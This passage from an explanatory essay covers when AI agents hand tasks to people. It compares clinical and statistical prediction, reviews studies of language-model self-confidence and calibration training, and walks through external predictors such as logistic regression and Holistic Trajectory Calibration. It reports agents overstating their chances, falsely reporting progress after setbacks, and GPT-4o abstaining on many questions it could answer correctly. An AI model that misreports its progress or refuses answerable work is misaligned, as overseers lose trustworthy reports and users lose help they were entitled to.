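
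However, the judges in this table who predicted grades were graduate students, not experts. Also, the figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee covers only 23 of the 111 students.

A small example shows why the weights matter so little. Suppose an agent's past success rate on similar tasks and the clarity of its instructions both predict whether it will succeed at a task. The two are measured on the same scale and are uncorrelated. The best formula gives past success rate twice the weight of clarity, and its predictions correlate at 0.50 with the outcome.

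| Weights on past success and clarity | Correlation with the best formula | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (best) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 1, applied inconsistently | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Equal weights lose almost no accuracy, and even reversing the order of the weights keeps four fifths of it. Getting the sign of a weight wrong lowers accuracy far more. The last row shows a judge who has the ideal weights but departs from them at random, and who is as consistent as Goldberg's typical psychologist. That judge is slightly less accurate than someone who applies the reversed weights every time.

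Fitted weights still help when there are enough cases to estimate them. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula, because with fewer, equal weights do better on new cases. In the table, the regression won clearly only in the psychosis study, which had 861 patients. An engineer with 100 recorded agent runs and ten features might do better to give the features equal weights and add them up.

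Language models show the same weakness on some tasks. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten yes-or-no questions about a kind of case and answered them for each example. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then combined the answers. In predicting which borrowers were at risk of default, this combination was right 69.0% of the time. Haiku judging the borrowers directly was right 50.7% of the time, little better than a coin toss. It called 77% to 85% of borrowers at risk and recognised at most about a quarter of the safe ones.

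Better weighting doesn't explain the whole gap, because only the regression had labelled examples to learn from. On another task, sorting news stories into four topics, the direct judgement scored higher, 89.7% to 81.3%.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the comparison with human judges. Sun, Sun and Geng tested nine models, all since overtaken, on three sets of reading questions. They compared each model's stated confidence in its answer with a regression that combined the model's replies to ten simpler sub-questions, such as whether a passage explicitly supports the answer. Across 25 pairings of a model with a question set, the stated confidence separated "yes" cases from "no" cases better in 18, the regression did better in 4, and 3 were ties. Simply averaging the replies also worked badly when high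 values pointed to "yes" on one sub-question and "no" on another, as expected from Dawes's argument about signs.

Essay grading falls in between. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that the best regressions on text features matched or beat language models, although the regressions could give fractional marks and the language models only whole ones. A model may also detect more than its scores reflect, like the doctors who coded the biopsies. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) argues this from the internal activations of models that grade summaries.

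These results suggest that a model combines facts well when the answer can be found in the text it is reading, and badly when it must guess how recorded facts relate to an uncertain outcome. Self-assessment involves both kinds of task. The model can look for contradictions in its own draft by reading it, but estimating how often similar drafts fail in use is more like predicting loan defaults.

### Neglect of base rates

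A base rate is how often something happens in cases of a given kind. People often neglect it when the details of a particular case are vivid. Suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of database migrations, and nothing looks wrong with the current one. If nothing looks wrong in 90% of the successes and 60% of the failures, the chance of success is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. An agent that considers only how smoothly the work went might report 90%.

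*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. More recent models seem better at the arithmetic. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the two models it tested used base rates "quite accurately" when asked to reason.

For deferral, a bigger problem is that the agent usually lacks the base rate. Its own success rate on migrations at a particular company, for example, isn't in its training data or its prompt unless someone puts it there. The model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained to escalate did much better when its prompt included such a figure. An engineer who has the figure can put it in the prompt or in a formula, so the agent's lack of it is a reason to keep records, whether the model or a formula makes the estimate.

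### Missing and biased feedback

Experts often don't find out how their predictions turned out. Dawes, Faust and Meehl ask how many clinical psychologists check years later whether their prognoses were right, and point out that those who do may misremember what they predicted. But a formula's weights come from recorded outcomes, and an analyst can update the weights as more outcomes come in.

The feedback that experts do get can be misleading because their predictions affect what happens. Dawes's example is a waiter who expects a poor tip, is less attentive as a result, and then gets a poor tip. When an admitted student does well, an admissions officer may credit their own judgment, even if the teaching made the difference.

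More feedback doesn't always help much, either. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a review of studies of human judgement, found that the most effective feedback was information about the task itself, such as how each fact relates to the outcome.

A deployed language model is less able than an expert to learn from its mistakes. Its weights normally stay fixed between tasks, so it learns nothing from earlier failures unless someone retrains it or puts the results in its prompt. It may also never see the outcome, for example if the code it wrote breaks a week after the session ends.

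The lack of feedback is easier to fix in a model than in a person, though. Meyer and colleagues list several methods for training models to state their confidence more accurately. Some fine-tune the model on examples, and others use reinforcement learning to reward good estimates. Training a model on its own record of successes and failures gives it the missing feedback. By the test used earlier for probes, a model trained this way is also partly an external predictor.

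Biased feedback affects external predictors too. When an agent defers, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so the record contains mostly cases that it did not defer. A predictor fitted to this record has little information about the deferred cases. One remedy is to have the agent draft an answer even when it defers, and later compare the draft with the human reviewer's decision.

### Recht's derivation

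*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a different explanation, which doesn't depend on how experts think. Recht argues that statistical prediction wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score.

Each of N cases has recorded data x and an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor gives each case a number p, and a scoring rule S(p, y) sets the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. The aim is to minimize the average penalty.

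Now group the cases that have identical data. A predictor that uses only x has to give every case in a group the same p, because it has no way to tell them apart. If a share q of the group succeeds, the group's average penalty is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The overall average is the average of these group penalties, weighted by group size. Changing the prediction for one group doesn't affect any other group's penalty, so the best policy minimises each one separately. The expression has no term for individual cases, so once the scoring rule is fixed, the best p depends only on q, the group's success rate.

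Under the Brier score, the penalty is (p − y)², so the group's average is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is zero when p = q, so the best prediction is the group's success rate.

Suppose 70% of the cases in a group succeed. Predicting 0.7 for every case gives an average penalty of 0.21. If an expert instead predicts 0.9 for half of the cases and 0.5 for the other half, but both halves have the same success rate, the expert's average penalty is 0.25. The extra 0.04 comes from predicting a difference between the halves that doesn't exist.

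But if the halves actually succeed 90% and 50% of the time, the expert's penalty falls to 0.17 and the expert wins. Recht's argument therefore doesn't prove that a formula beats an expert who has noticed something outside the recorded data. Recht quotes Meehl's proposal for such experts, which was to record how often they are right when they say a case is different. If they are right often enough, an analyst can add their impression to the data as another fact.

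The derivation also finds the best prediction using the success rates of the same cases being scored. A formula used in practice has to rely on rates from past cases, and there may be too few to estimate them. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million possible groups, most of which will be empty. A regression avoids this problem by assuming that each fact contributes separately, which may be wrong.

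Recht says the argument for formulas holds only if there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, people evaluate predictions by their average performance, and future cases are like past ones. Under these conditions, the choice of score determines which method is best, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". Recht calls the contest between formulas and people a "rigged game" because the organisers have already turned the problem into one that a machine can solve.

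Recht does not conclude that formulas should make all such decisions. Heavy use of them can erode expertise and remove discretion, and the people whom a decision affects care more about their own case than about the average. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a related objection in 1942, arguing that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, since the causes in that person's life will produce one result or the other. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to such arguments in 1952 that if every patient were unique, doctors would have no basis for choosing a treatment either, because they also rely on what happened to earlier patients.

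The focus on averages is much less of a problem for someone setting a deferral policy. A company whose agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month pays the total cost of its errors and reviews, and minimising the total is the same as minimising the average. Chow's threshold is designed to minimise average cost. But a customer who loses a valid claim gains nothing from the policy's good average. The company can account for this by setting a higher cost for wrongful refusals, or by giving customers a right to have a person look at their case. Averages are also a poor guide to disasters too rare to appear in the record.

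Agents meet some of the other conditions better than others. They leave machine-readable logs, so the data is easier to collect than it was for parole boards. Some tasks have two clear outcomes, such as a test that passes or fails, but people may disagree about whether a research report succeeded. The most doubtful assumption is that the future will be like the past, because companies often replace their models.

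### The argument by analogy

The case for carrying these findings over to AI agents has five premises.

1. Given the same cases, formulas fitted to outcomes predict at least as well as experts in most fields.
2. They do so because experts are inconsistent, weigh facts badly and lack feedback.
3. A language model has these weaknesses when it estimates its own chance of success.
4. Operators can collect enough reliable records of an agent's successes and failures, on cases like the ones it will meet.
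5. Whoever sets the deferral policy wants the lowest average cost.

If all five premises are true, an external predictor should usually supply the estimate. The reviews of human experts support the first premise, with bedside diagnosis as the main exception. Goldberg's and Dawes's results support what the second says about noise and weighting, but the evidence about feedback is less direct. Whether the fourth is true depends on the job, and the fifth is true of most organisations that run agents on a large scale.

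The third premise is the weakest. Models lack feedback about their own work unless someone supplies it, but their inconsistency can be partly corrected, and the evidence on how they weigh facts is mixed. Models also differ from human experts in several ways that weaken the analogy.

A language model is already a statistical predictor. Recht treats a mechanical rule and an algorithm as the same thing, and by that definition a model's stated confidence, at fixed settings, is a mechanical prediction. Comparing it with an external predictor therefore means comparing two algorithms. The model was trained on a vast amount of text and perhaps some feedback on its answers, while the external predictor was trained on this agent's results on this kind of work. Any advantage the external predictor has would come from more relevant data.

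An AI model can also gain a formula's advantages by using one. The online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) suggests that clinicians may be doing about as well as anyone can in limited time with a brain unsuited to arithmetic. An agent that can run code doesn't have this difficulty with arithmetic. If it has access to the record of past attempts, it can fit the regression itself and report the result.

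The agent may also know more than the predictor. It has read the whole task and its own work, while a simple formula might have only the task's type and length. If the agent beats the formula, this extra information could be why, as with the clinicians. Dawes, Faust and Meehl give an example from intensive care, where specialists who had examined their patients predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Its successor, APACHE-III, later beat doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

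Finally, the external predictor may not be a simple formula. Engineers can train a second language model on the agent's successes and failures, and let it read everything the agent read. This predictor learns from feedback, but rewording a task may change its estimate, and nobody can inspect its weights as they could check the points in Burgess's parole score. The psychologists' results offer some support for fitting it to recorded outcomes, but they can't show that it will combine facts better than the agent does, because the rules that beat their experts were mostly sums of a few factors.

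## How well do AI models judge whether they will succeed?

Models are usually better than chance at ranking the tasks they will get right above the ones they will get wrong, though how much better depends heavily on the task. Most also overestimate their chances of success. The early, encouraging results came from short questions with known answers.

### Short questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration.

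"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also showed models their own answers and measured the probability they assigned to "True". Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. But the ratings were well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, most ratings were close to 50%.

In a third test, the model had to predict, before answering, whether it knew the answer. The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86.

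Most of these models had only learned to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tried versions that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses people prefer. These versions gave badly miscalibrated probabilities, but a single rescaling largely corrected them on three tests.

### Agents

Agents have a harder task, because they must predict the result of a long series of actions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded by newer releases, on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, once from the task and the existing code alone and once after seeing the finished change. In a third version, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

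| Model | Actual success | Predicted, after seeing the change | AUROC before the work | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Seeing the finished work didn't help them tell good changes from bad ones, and may have made them worse at it, perhaps because a plausible-looking change is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC columns could be due to chance. The estimators couldn't run code, so an agent that can test its own work might do better.

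Asking GPT for bugs lowered its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but only by lowering its estimates for good and bad changes alike. Rescaling its original estimates against the outcomes lowered the error to 0.01. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because estimates with an AUROC of 0.58 contain so little information that, once rescaled, most of them must be fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%.

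The models' estimates of their chance of success also fell as they worked, without becoming more accurate. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through a task, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters. It fell about as much on tasks that Claude completed as on those it failed. An operator who stepped in whenever confidence fell would have interrupted successful and failing runs almost equally.

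More recent models were better at judging whether they would succeed, though on different tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo v2.6 Pro. Each model controlled a simulated household agent in 100 tasks, such as finding and eating some bread. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress without reporting an error. Before, during and after each task, the model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet and gave the probability that this forecast was exactly right.

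When given before the task began, these probabilities had AUROCs from 0.72 for Gemini to 0.87 for Luna. The higher scores may be partly due to the choice of tasks. Some required only a wave of the hand while others combined several goals, so the instructions alone indicated much of a task's difficulty. By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks were nearly all hard.

The household agents were also overconfident and poor at detecting setbacks. Late in a task, they overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run, DeepSeek picked up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. The simulator then made it drop the mop, and DeepSeek reported, again with 99% confidence, that nothing had changed. False reports of progress also raised the models' confidence in the final result, so one undetected failure could distort every later estimate.

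Here too, a simple correction fixed much of the overconfidence. For each model, Yang and colleagues fitted a curve that converts stated success rates into actual ones, then tested it on tasks left out of the fitting. The calibration error fell for all eight models and every type of judgement.

### What makes a model abstain

A model's self-assessment matters for deferral only if it affects what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it does by directly changing a model's internal confidence. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered factual questions with four answer options and a fifth option to abstain. The team averaged the model's internal activations separately over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only weakly preferred one.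 The difference between the two averages gave a direction that the team could add to the activations on new questions to raise confidence, or subtract to lower it.

Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. The team estimates that about two thirds of the effect came from moving probability between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

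The experiment doesn't completely separate confidence from willingness to answer. Gemma's probability of abstaining differed between the two sets of questions, so the direction probably includes an inclination to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. The experiment is still good evidence that internal signals related to confidence control whether Gemma abstains.

The choice to abstain can still be a poor one. In the same study, GPT-4o was tested without any change to its activations and tended to abstain when its rescaled token probability was below about 77%. It skipped 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% in an earlier round where it had to answer every question. Assuming its answers would have been the same as in that round, about 60% of those it withheld were right. The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might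 have no correct option, although every question had one.

This result means that an agent with more accurate internal confidence should make better decisions about when to defer. It also means that an operator cannot use the agent's decision to go ahead as an independent check on its confidence, because the same error can affect both.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined what stated confidence measures. Each model answered a question and reported its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it or tell the user "I don't know". The study tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B, and Qwen 3 235B with and without reasoning.

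The models' stated confidence predicted whether they would commit to an answer much better than whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Rescaled token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In the models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 versus 0.51 to 0.68.

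Even if stated confidence were a calibrated estimate of correctness, it would predict a model's choice to commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model commits whenever its confidence is above 80%. Its confidence then predicts the choice perfectly, but it can't predict correctness perfectly, because one in ten of the answers given with 90% confidence should be wrong. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

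That test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence about whether an answer is right. This is doubtful for reasoning models, which may reach an answer long before they write it. In four of the seven comparisons with such models, stated confidence was the better predictor of correctness.

A high stated confidence is therefore partly a sign that the model will keep its answer. It is also somewhat informative about whether the answer is correct, and every model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones. When a model answers without reasoning and its provider releases token probabilities, an operator should prefer them to stated confidence. With a reasoning model, stated confidence may be the best signal available, but the operator needs to check it against recorded outcomes.

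### Announcing the payoffs

A prompt can also tell the model how errors and abstentions are scored. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile when the chance p of being right is above 70%, which is when p − (1 − p) > 0.4. The table shows the results on questions mostly about obscure facts. The last column is calculated from the error rates.

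| Model | Wrong answers with a plain prompt | Share answered with payoffs | Wrong answers with payoffs | Points per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56% | 35.5% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 71% | 32.2% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 45% | 51.5% | −0.03 |

The prompt reduced errors in all three models, but none of them abstained enough. Each earned less than 0.4 points per answer, so it would have scored higher by responding "I don't know" every time.

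The models also responded to the payoffs in the wrong proportions. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 point to 100, the confidence a model needs before answering should rise from 70% to over 99%. But Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's behaviour depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. An operator who only tells an agent that mistakes carry a large penalty may therefore not make it much more cautious.

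Without the request for a confidence score, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions and got worse at choosing which to skip. But even when it gave a score, the model didn't always make the best use of it. When the researchers used a cut-off on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence to select the same share of questions as it answered with the payoff prompt, 32.3% of the answers were wrong, slightly fewer than with the payoff prompt. For the other two models, the payoff prompt did better than the cut-off.

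### Rewarding honest confidence

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* why reinforcement learning tends to make models overconfident. Ordinary text prediction trains a model to match how often each output occurs in its data, while reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn more reward. Suppose one answer to an ambiguous question is right 60% of the time and every alternative is right less often. A model that matches frequencies gives that answer a probability of 60%, but one that maximises reward learns to give it every time, so its probability approaches 100% even though the answer is still wrong 40% of the time.

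Xie and colleagues took a version of Qwen3-4B already trained with reinforcement learning and trained it further on worked examples, many of them drawn from the model's own correct answers. Across seven tests, its average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The training data covered the same seven kinds of task, so these results don't show that the model would also improve on other kinds.

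Another approach is to change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer with a confidence q. The reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

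Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence reports also let a model gain by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, reported honestly at 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported with zero confidence, earns 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

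On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. It was right 63% of the time, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% on almost every question. With the Brier term, the calibration error was 0.03 and the AUROC was 0.69, while accuracy was almost the same at 62%.

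### Training an agent on the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether a whole episode would succeed, whereas Damani and colleagues rewarded confidence in a single answer. At every step, the agent chose an action and rated the episode's chance of success from 0 to 100. The reward for each step included 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and Y is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if it failed. Smaller terms rewarded the correct format and, in some versions, discouraged extreme confidence.

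The first experiments used recorded episodes from three simulated environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. The table uses AUROC to show how well different signals at a single step predicted the episode's outcome.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
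| Token probabilities, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step number and output length | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

Training improved stated confidence from about chance to a useful level at predicting success. The form of the reward made little difference. In WebShop, six versions of the calibration reward produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without one. However, the average entropy of the untrained agent's token probabilities was already about as informative as the trained agent's stated confidence. The WebShop figures are uncertain because the test data contained only about 20 successful steps.

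In the last row of the table, a regression that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. This looks like a serious objection to the whole method.

But the step number's advantage in this comparison has little to do with foresight. Successful episodes end early, while failing ones tend to continue until the step limit, so late steps come mostly from failures. If 20 of 100 episodes succeed after 10 steps each and the other 80 fail after 30, every step after the tenth belongs to a failure. Ranking steps by number alone, with earlier steps rated more likely to lead to success, then gives an AUROC of 0.83. Within the first three steps, the same ranking gives 0.50, because every episode includes all three.

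Hathidara found the same pattern when the agent ran live in ALFWorld. Step number alone had an AUROC of about 0.82 over whole episodes and 0.50 in the first three steps. Knowing that an agent has taken 25 steps is useful for stopping it, but by then it has spent most of the effort and may have done some damage. In the recorded data, trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 after Hathidara removed what step number and output length could explain. Untrained confidence fell to about chance. The live tests didn't include output length, so we don't know how much it could predict early in an episode.

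The live training used several attempts at each task and four versions of the calibration reward. It reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate of about 20%. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning to be less confident. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the roughly 5% of steps that belonged to successful episodes.

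Little else changed over whole episodes. Brier scores improved from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that always reported the overall success rate for steps would have scored in the same range. In the first three steps, the trained agents did slightly better than this constant forecast, and their AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

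Hathidara then asked whether the agent had learned which tasks it fails or which attempts are going badly. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes differences in difficulty. Here, the AUROC in the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no detectable improvement. The gain came from better distinguishing between tasks, and it appeared at the first step. Before training, with random sampling switched off, the agent had reported exactly 50% at the start of all 64 tasks in a set.

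The training method helps explain this. It compares several attempts at the same task, which often all fail or all succeed. When that happens, the reward pushes the agent's confidence towards the shared outcome at every step, so the agent learns about the task but not about differences between attempts.

In TextWorld, however, trained confidence did get better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task in the first few steps, although Hathidara couldn't tell how much of this came from the calibration reward. The ALFWorld comparison used only 15 to 20 tasks and had mixed results, so it doesn't rule out a modest improvement. A 14-billion-parameter version of the agent improved slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73 overall, which could be due to chance.

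An agent that knows which tasks it tends to fail can hand over a case before it starts, though a table of past success rates by type of task might provide much of the same information. If the agent could also tell when an attempt was failing, it could stop halfway through a task that it normally completes. Training hasn't yet reliably produced this ability.

### What training repairs and what it leaves

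Training mostly corrects a model's overall level of confidence, and it does so less well on unfamiliar tasks. Damani and colleagues tested a model they had trained on HotpotQA on six other sets of questions. Its calibration error on those sets was 0.21, seven times its error on HotpotQA but still about half that of the untrained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration on these questions worse than it was without training.

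Kadavath and colleagues found a similar limit in 2022. After training on trivia alone, their largest model could predict fairly well which arithmetic problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.93. When it had to supply the last word of a passage, its AUROC was only 0.61, and it gave nearly every case a low chance of success. Adding examples of that task to the training raised the AUROC to 0.85.

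An agent trained this way therefore needs recorded outcomes from the work it will actually do, as an external predictor does. The more recent training experiments, by Damani and colleagues, Xie and colleagues and Hathidara, also used small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks that a program could mark. It is therefore unclear how well such training would work for a frontier agent whose tasks take hours and whose mistakes may not be discovered until much later.

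## How do external predictors work, and do they do better?

External predictors usually give better estimates than an acting model that has not been trained to assess itself. They improve calibration a lot and discrimination less. Much of the gain comes from the record of past outcomes, which an engineer could also use to train the acting model. A predictor can also score well just by recognising hard tasks, so many published scores are weak evidence that it can detect when a particular run is going wrong.

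### Building a predictor

Suppose a company's agent handles refund requests, and staff have marked 800 of its finished runs as successes or failures. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The company wants to know which refunds to release and which to pass to a person. An engineer uses 400 of the runs to fit a formula, 200 to recalibrate it and 200 to choose a threshold.

The engineer can use only inputs available when the predictor decides. A predictor consulted just before a refund goes out can use the agent's whole run, but one that decides whether the agent should start can use only the customer's request. Here the inputs are z, the average probability that the agent gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote, and f, the number of tool calls that returned an error. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses z alone as a simple predictor, leaving out any last step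 that only submits the answer, because the solution already exists by then.

Logistic regression combines the inputs into a weighted sum L, called the log-odds, and converts it into a probability of success p:

L = −14 + 20z − f

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

The fitting program searches for the weights with the lowest average penalty on the 400 runs. The penalty for a run is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the formula assigned to the outcome. For a predicted success probability of 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 if the run succeeded and 2.13 if it failed.

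On the next 200 runs, the predictions are too high and too extreme, as often happens with new cases. The engineer corrects them with Platt scaling, a second logistic regression whose only input is L. The corrected log-odds are 0.8L − 0.2.

| Run | z | f | L | First estimate | Recalibrated | At a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.953 | Release |
| B | 0.90 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.900 | Defer |
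| C | 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.802 | Defer |
| D | 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | Defer |

Without the correction, the company would have released run B.

The threshold of 0.95 comes from Chow's rule, with a cost of 20 for an error and 1 for a deferral. The engineer checks it on the last 200 runs. Of these, 80 have an estimate of at least 0.95, with 2 failures. Another 50 are between 0.90 and 0.95, also with 2 failures, and 40 are between 0.80 and 0.90, with 6 failures. The total cost is 160 at a threshold of 0.95, 150 at 0.90 and 230 at 0.80. Although the cost is lowest at 0.90, 200 runs are too few to settle the question when errors are rare and costly, because one more failure in the middle group would have raised the cost at 0.90 to 170, above the cost at 0.95.

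### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces a larger predictor of the same kind, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It is a logistic regression on 48 features of an agent's run, grouped into four families.

| Family | Features | What they measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How token probabilities change during the run | The largest drop between one step and the next |
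| Position | 14 | The first and last steps | The average token probability in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | How even the probabilities are within steps | How much this evenness varies from step to step |
| Structure | 5 | Length | The number of steps |

Apart from five measures of length, HTC's inputs all come from the probabilities that the agent gave to its own tokens, so HTC never uses the text of the task or the answer. It is therefore a mechanical combination of internal signals, much like the regression on the biopsy features that doctors had coded. It counts as external because past outcomes set the weights. By the paper's definitions, four of the 48 features are exact copies of others under different names, which doesn't harm the predictions.

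Looking only at the last step can be misleading because a task may need every step to go right. If a task needs five independent steps to go right, and the first four each have a 90% chance and the last has a 95% chance, it succeeds only 62% of the time.

An ordinary regression with 48 weights and only a few hundred runs would overfit. Dawes's advice of 15 to 20 cases per fact would require at least 720 runs. To limit overfitting, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for large weights. The full version of HTC uses a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights, which shrinks them all. The reduced version uses one that grows with their absolute sizes, which sets many to exactly zero. It kept about 14 features on SimpleQA (factual questions), 23 on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (questions that are hard even for experts).

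The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since surpassed, and attempted about 500 questions from each set. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time on a sample. The table compares the reduced version of HTC with the agent's stated confidence and with the rescaled average token probability from its last step.

| Questions | Source of the estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
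|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | HTC | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | HTC | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
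| | HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The calibration figures are unfair to self-assessment because HTC was trained on several hundred labeled runs in each set, while the stated confidence was not adjusted to any outcomes. Applying Platt scaling to the stated confidence, using the same runs, would probably have removed most of its calibration error.

Zhang and colleagues produced the rescaled row with temperature scaling, which normally divides the log-odds by a constant. That can lower an estimate of 90% towards 50% but never below it. On HLE, where the agent was usually wrong, a confident agent would still have been far too confident after the correction, so the rescaled row doesn't fill this gap.

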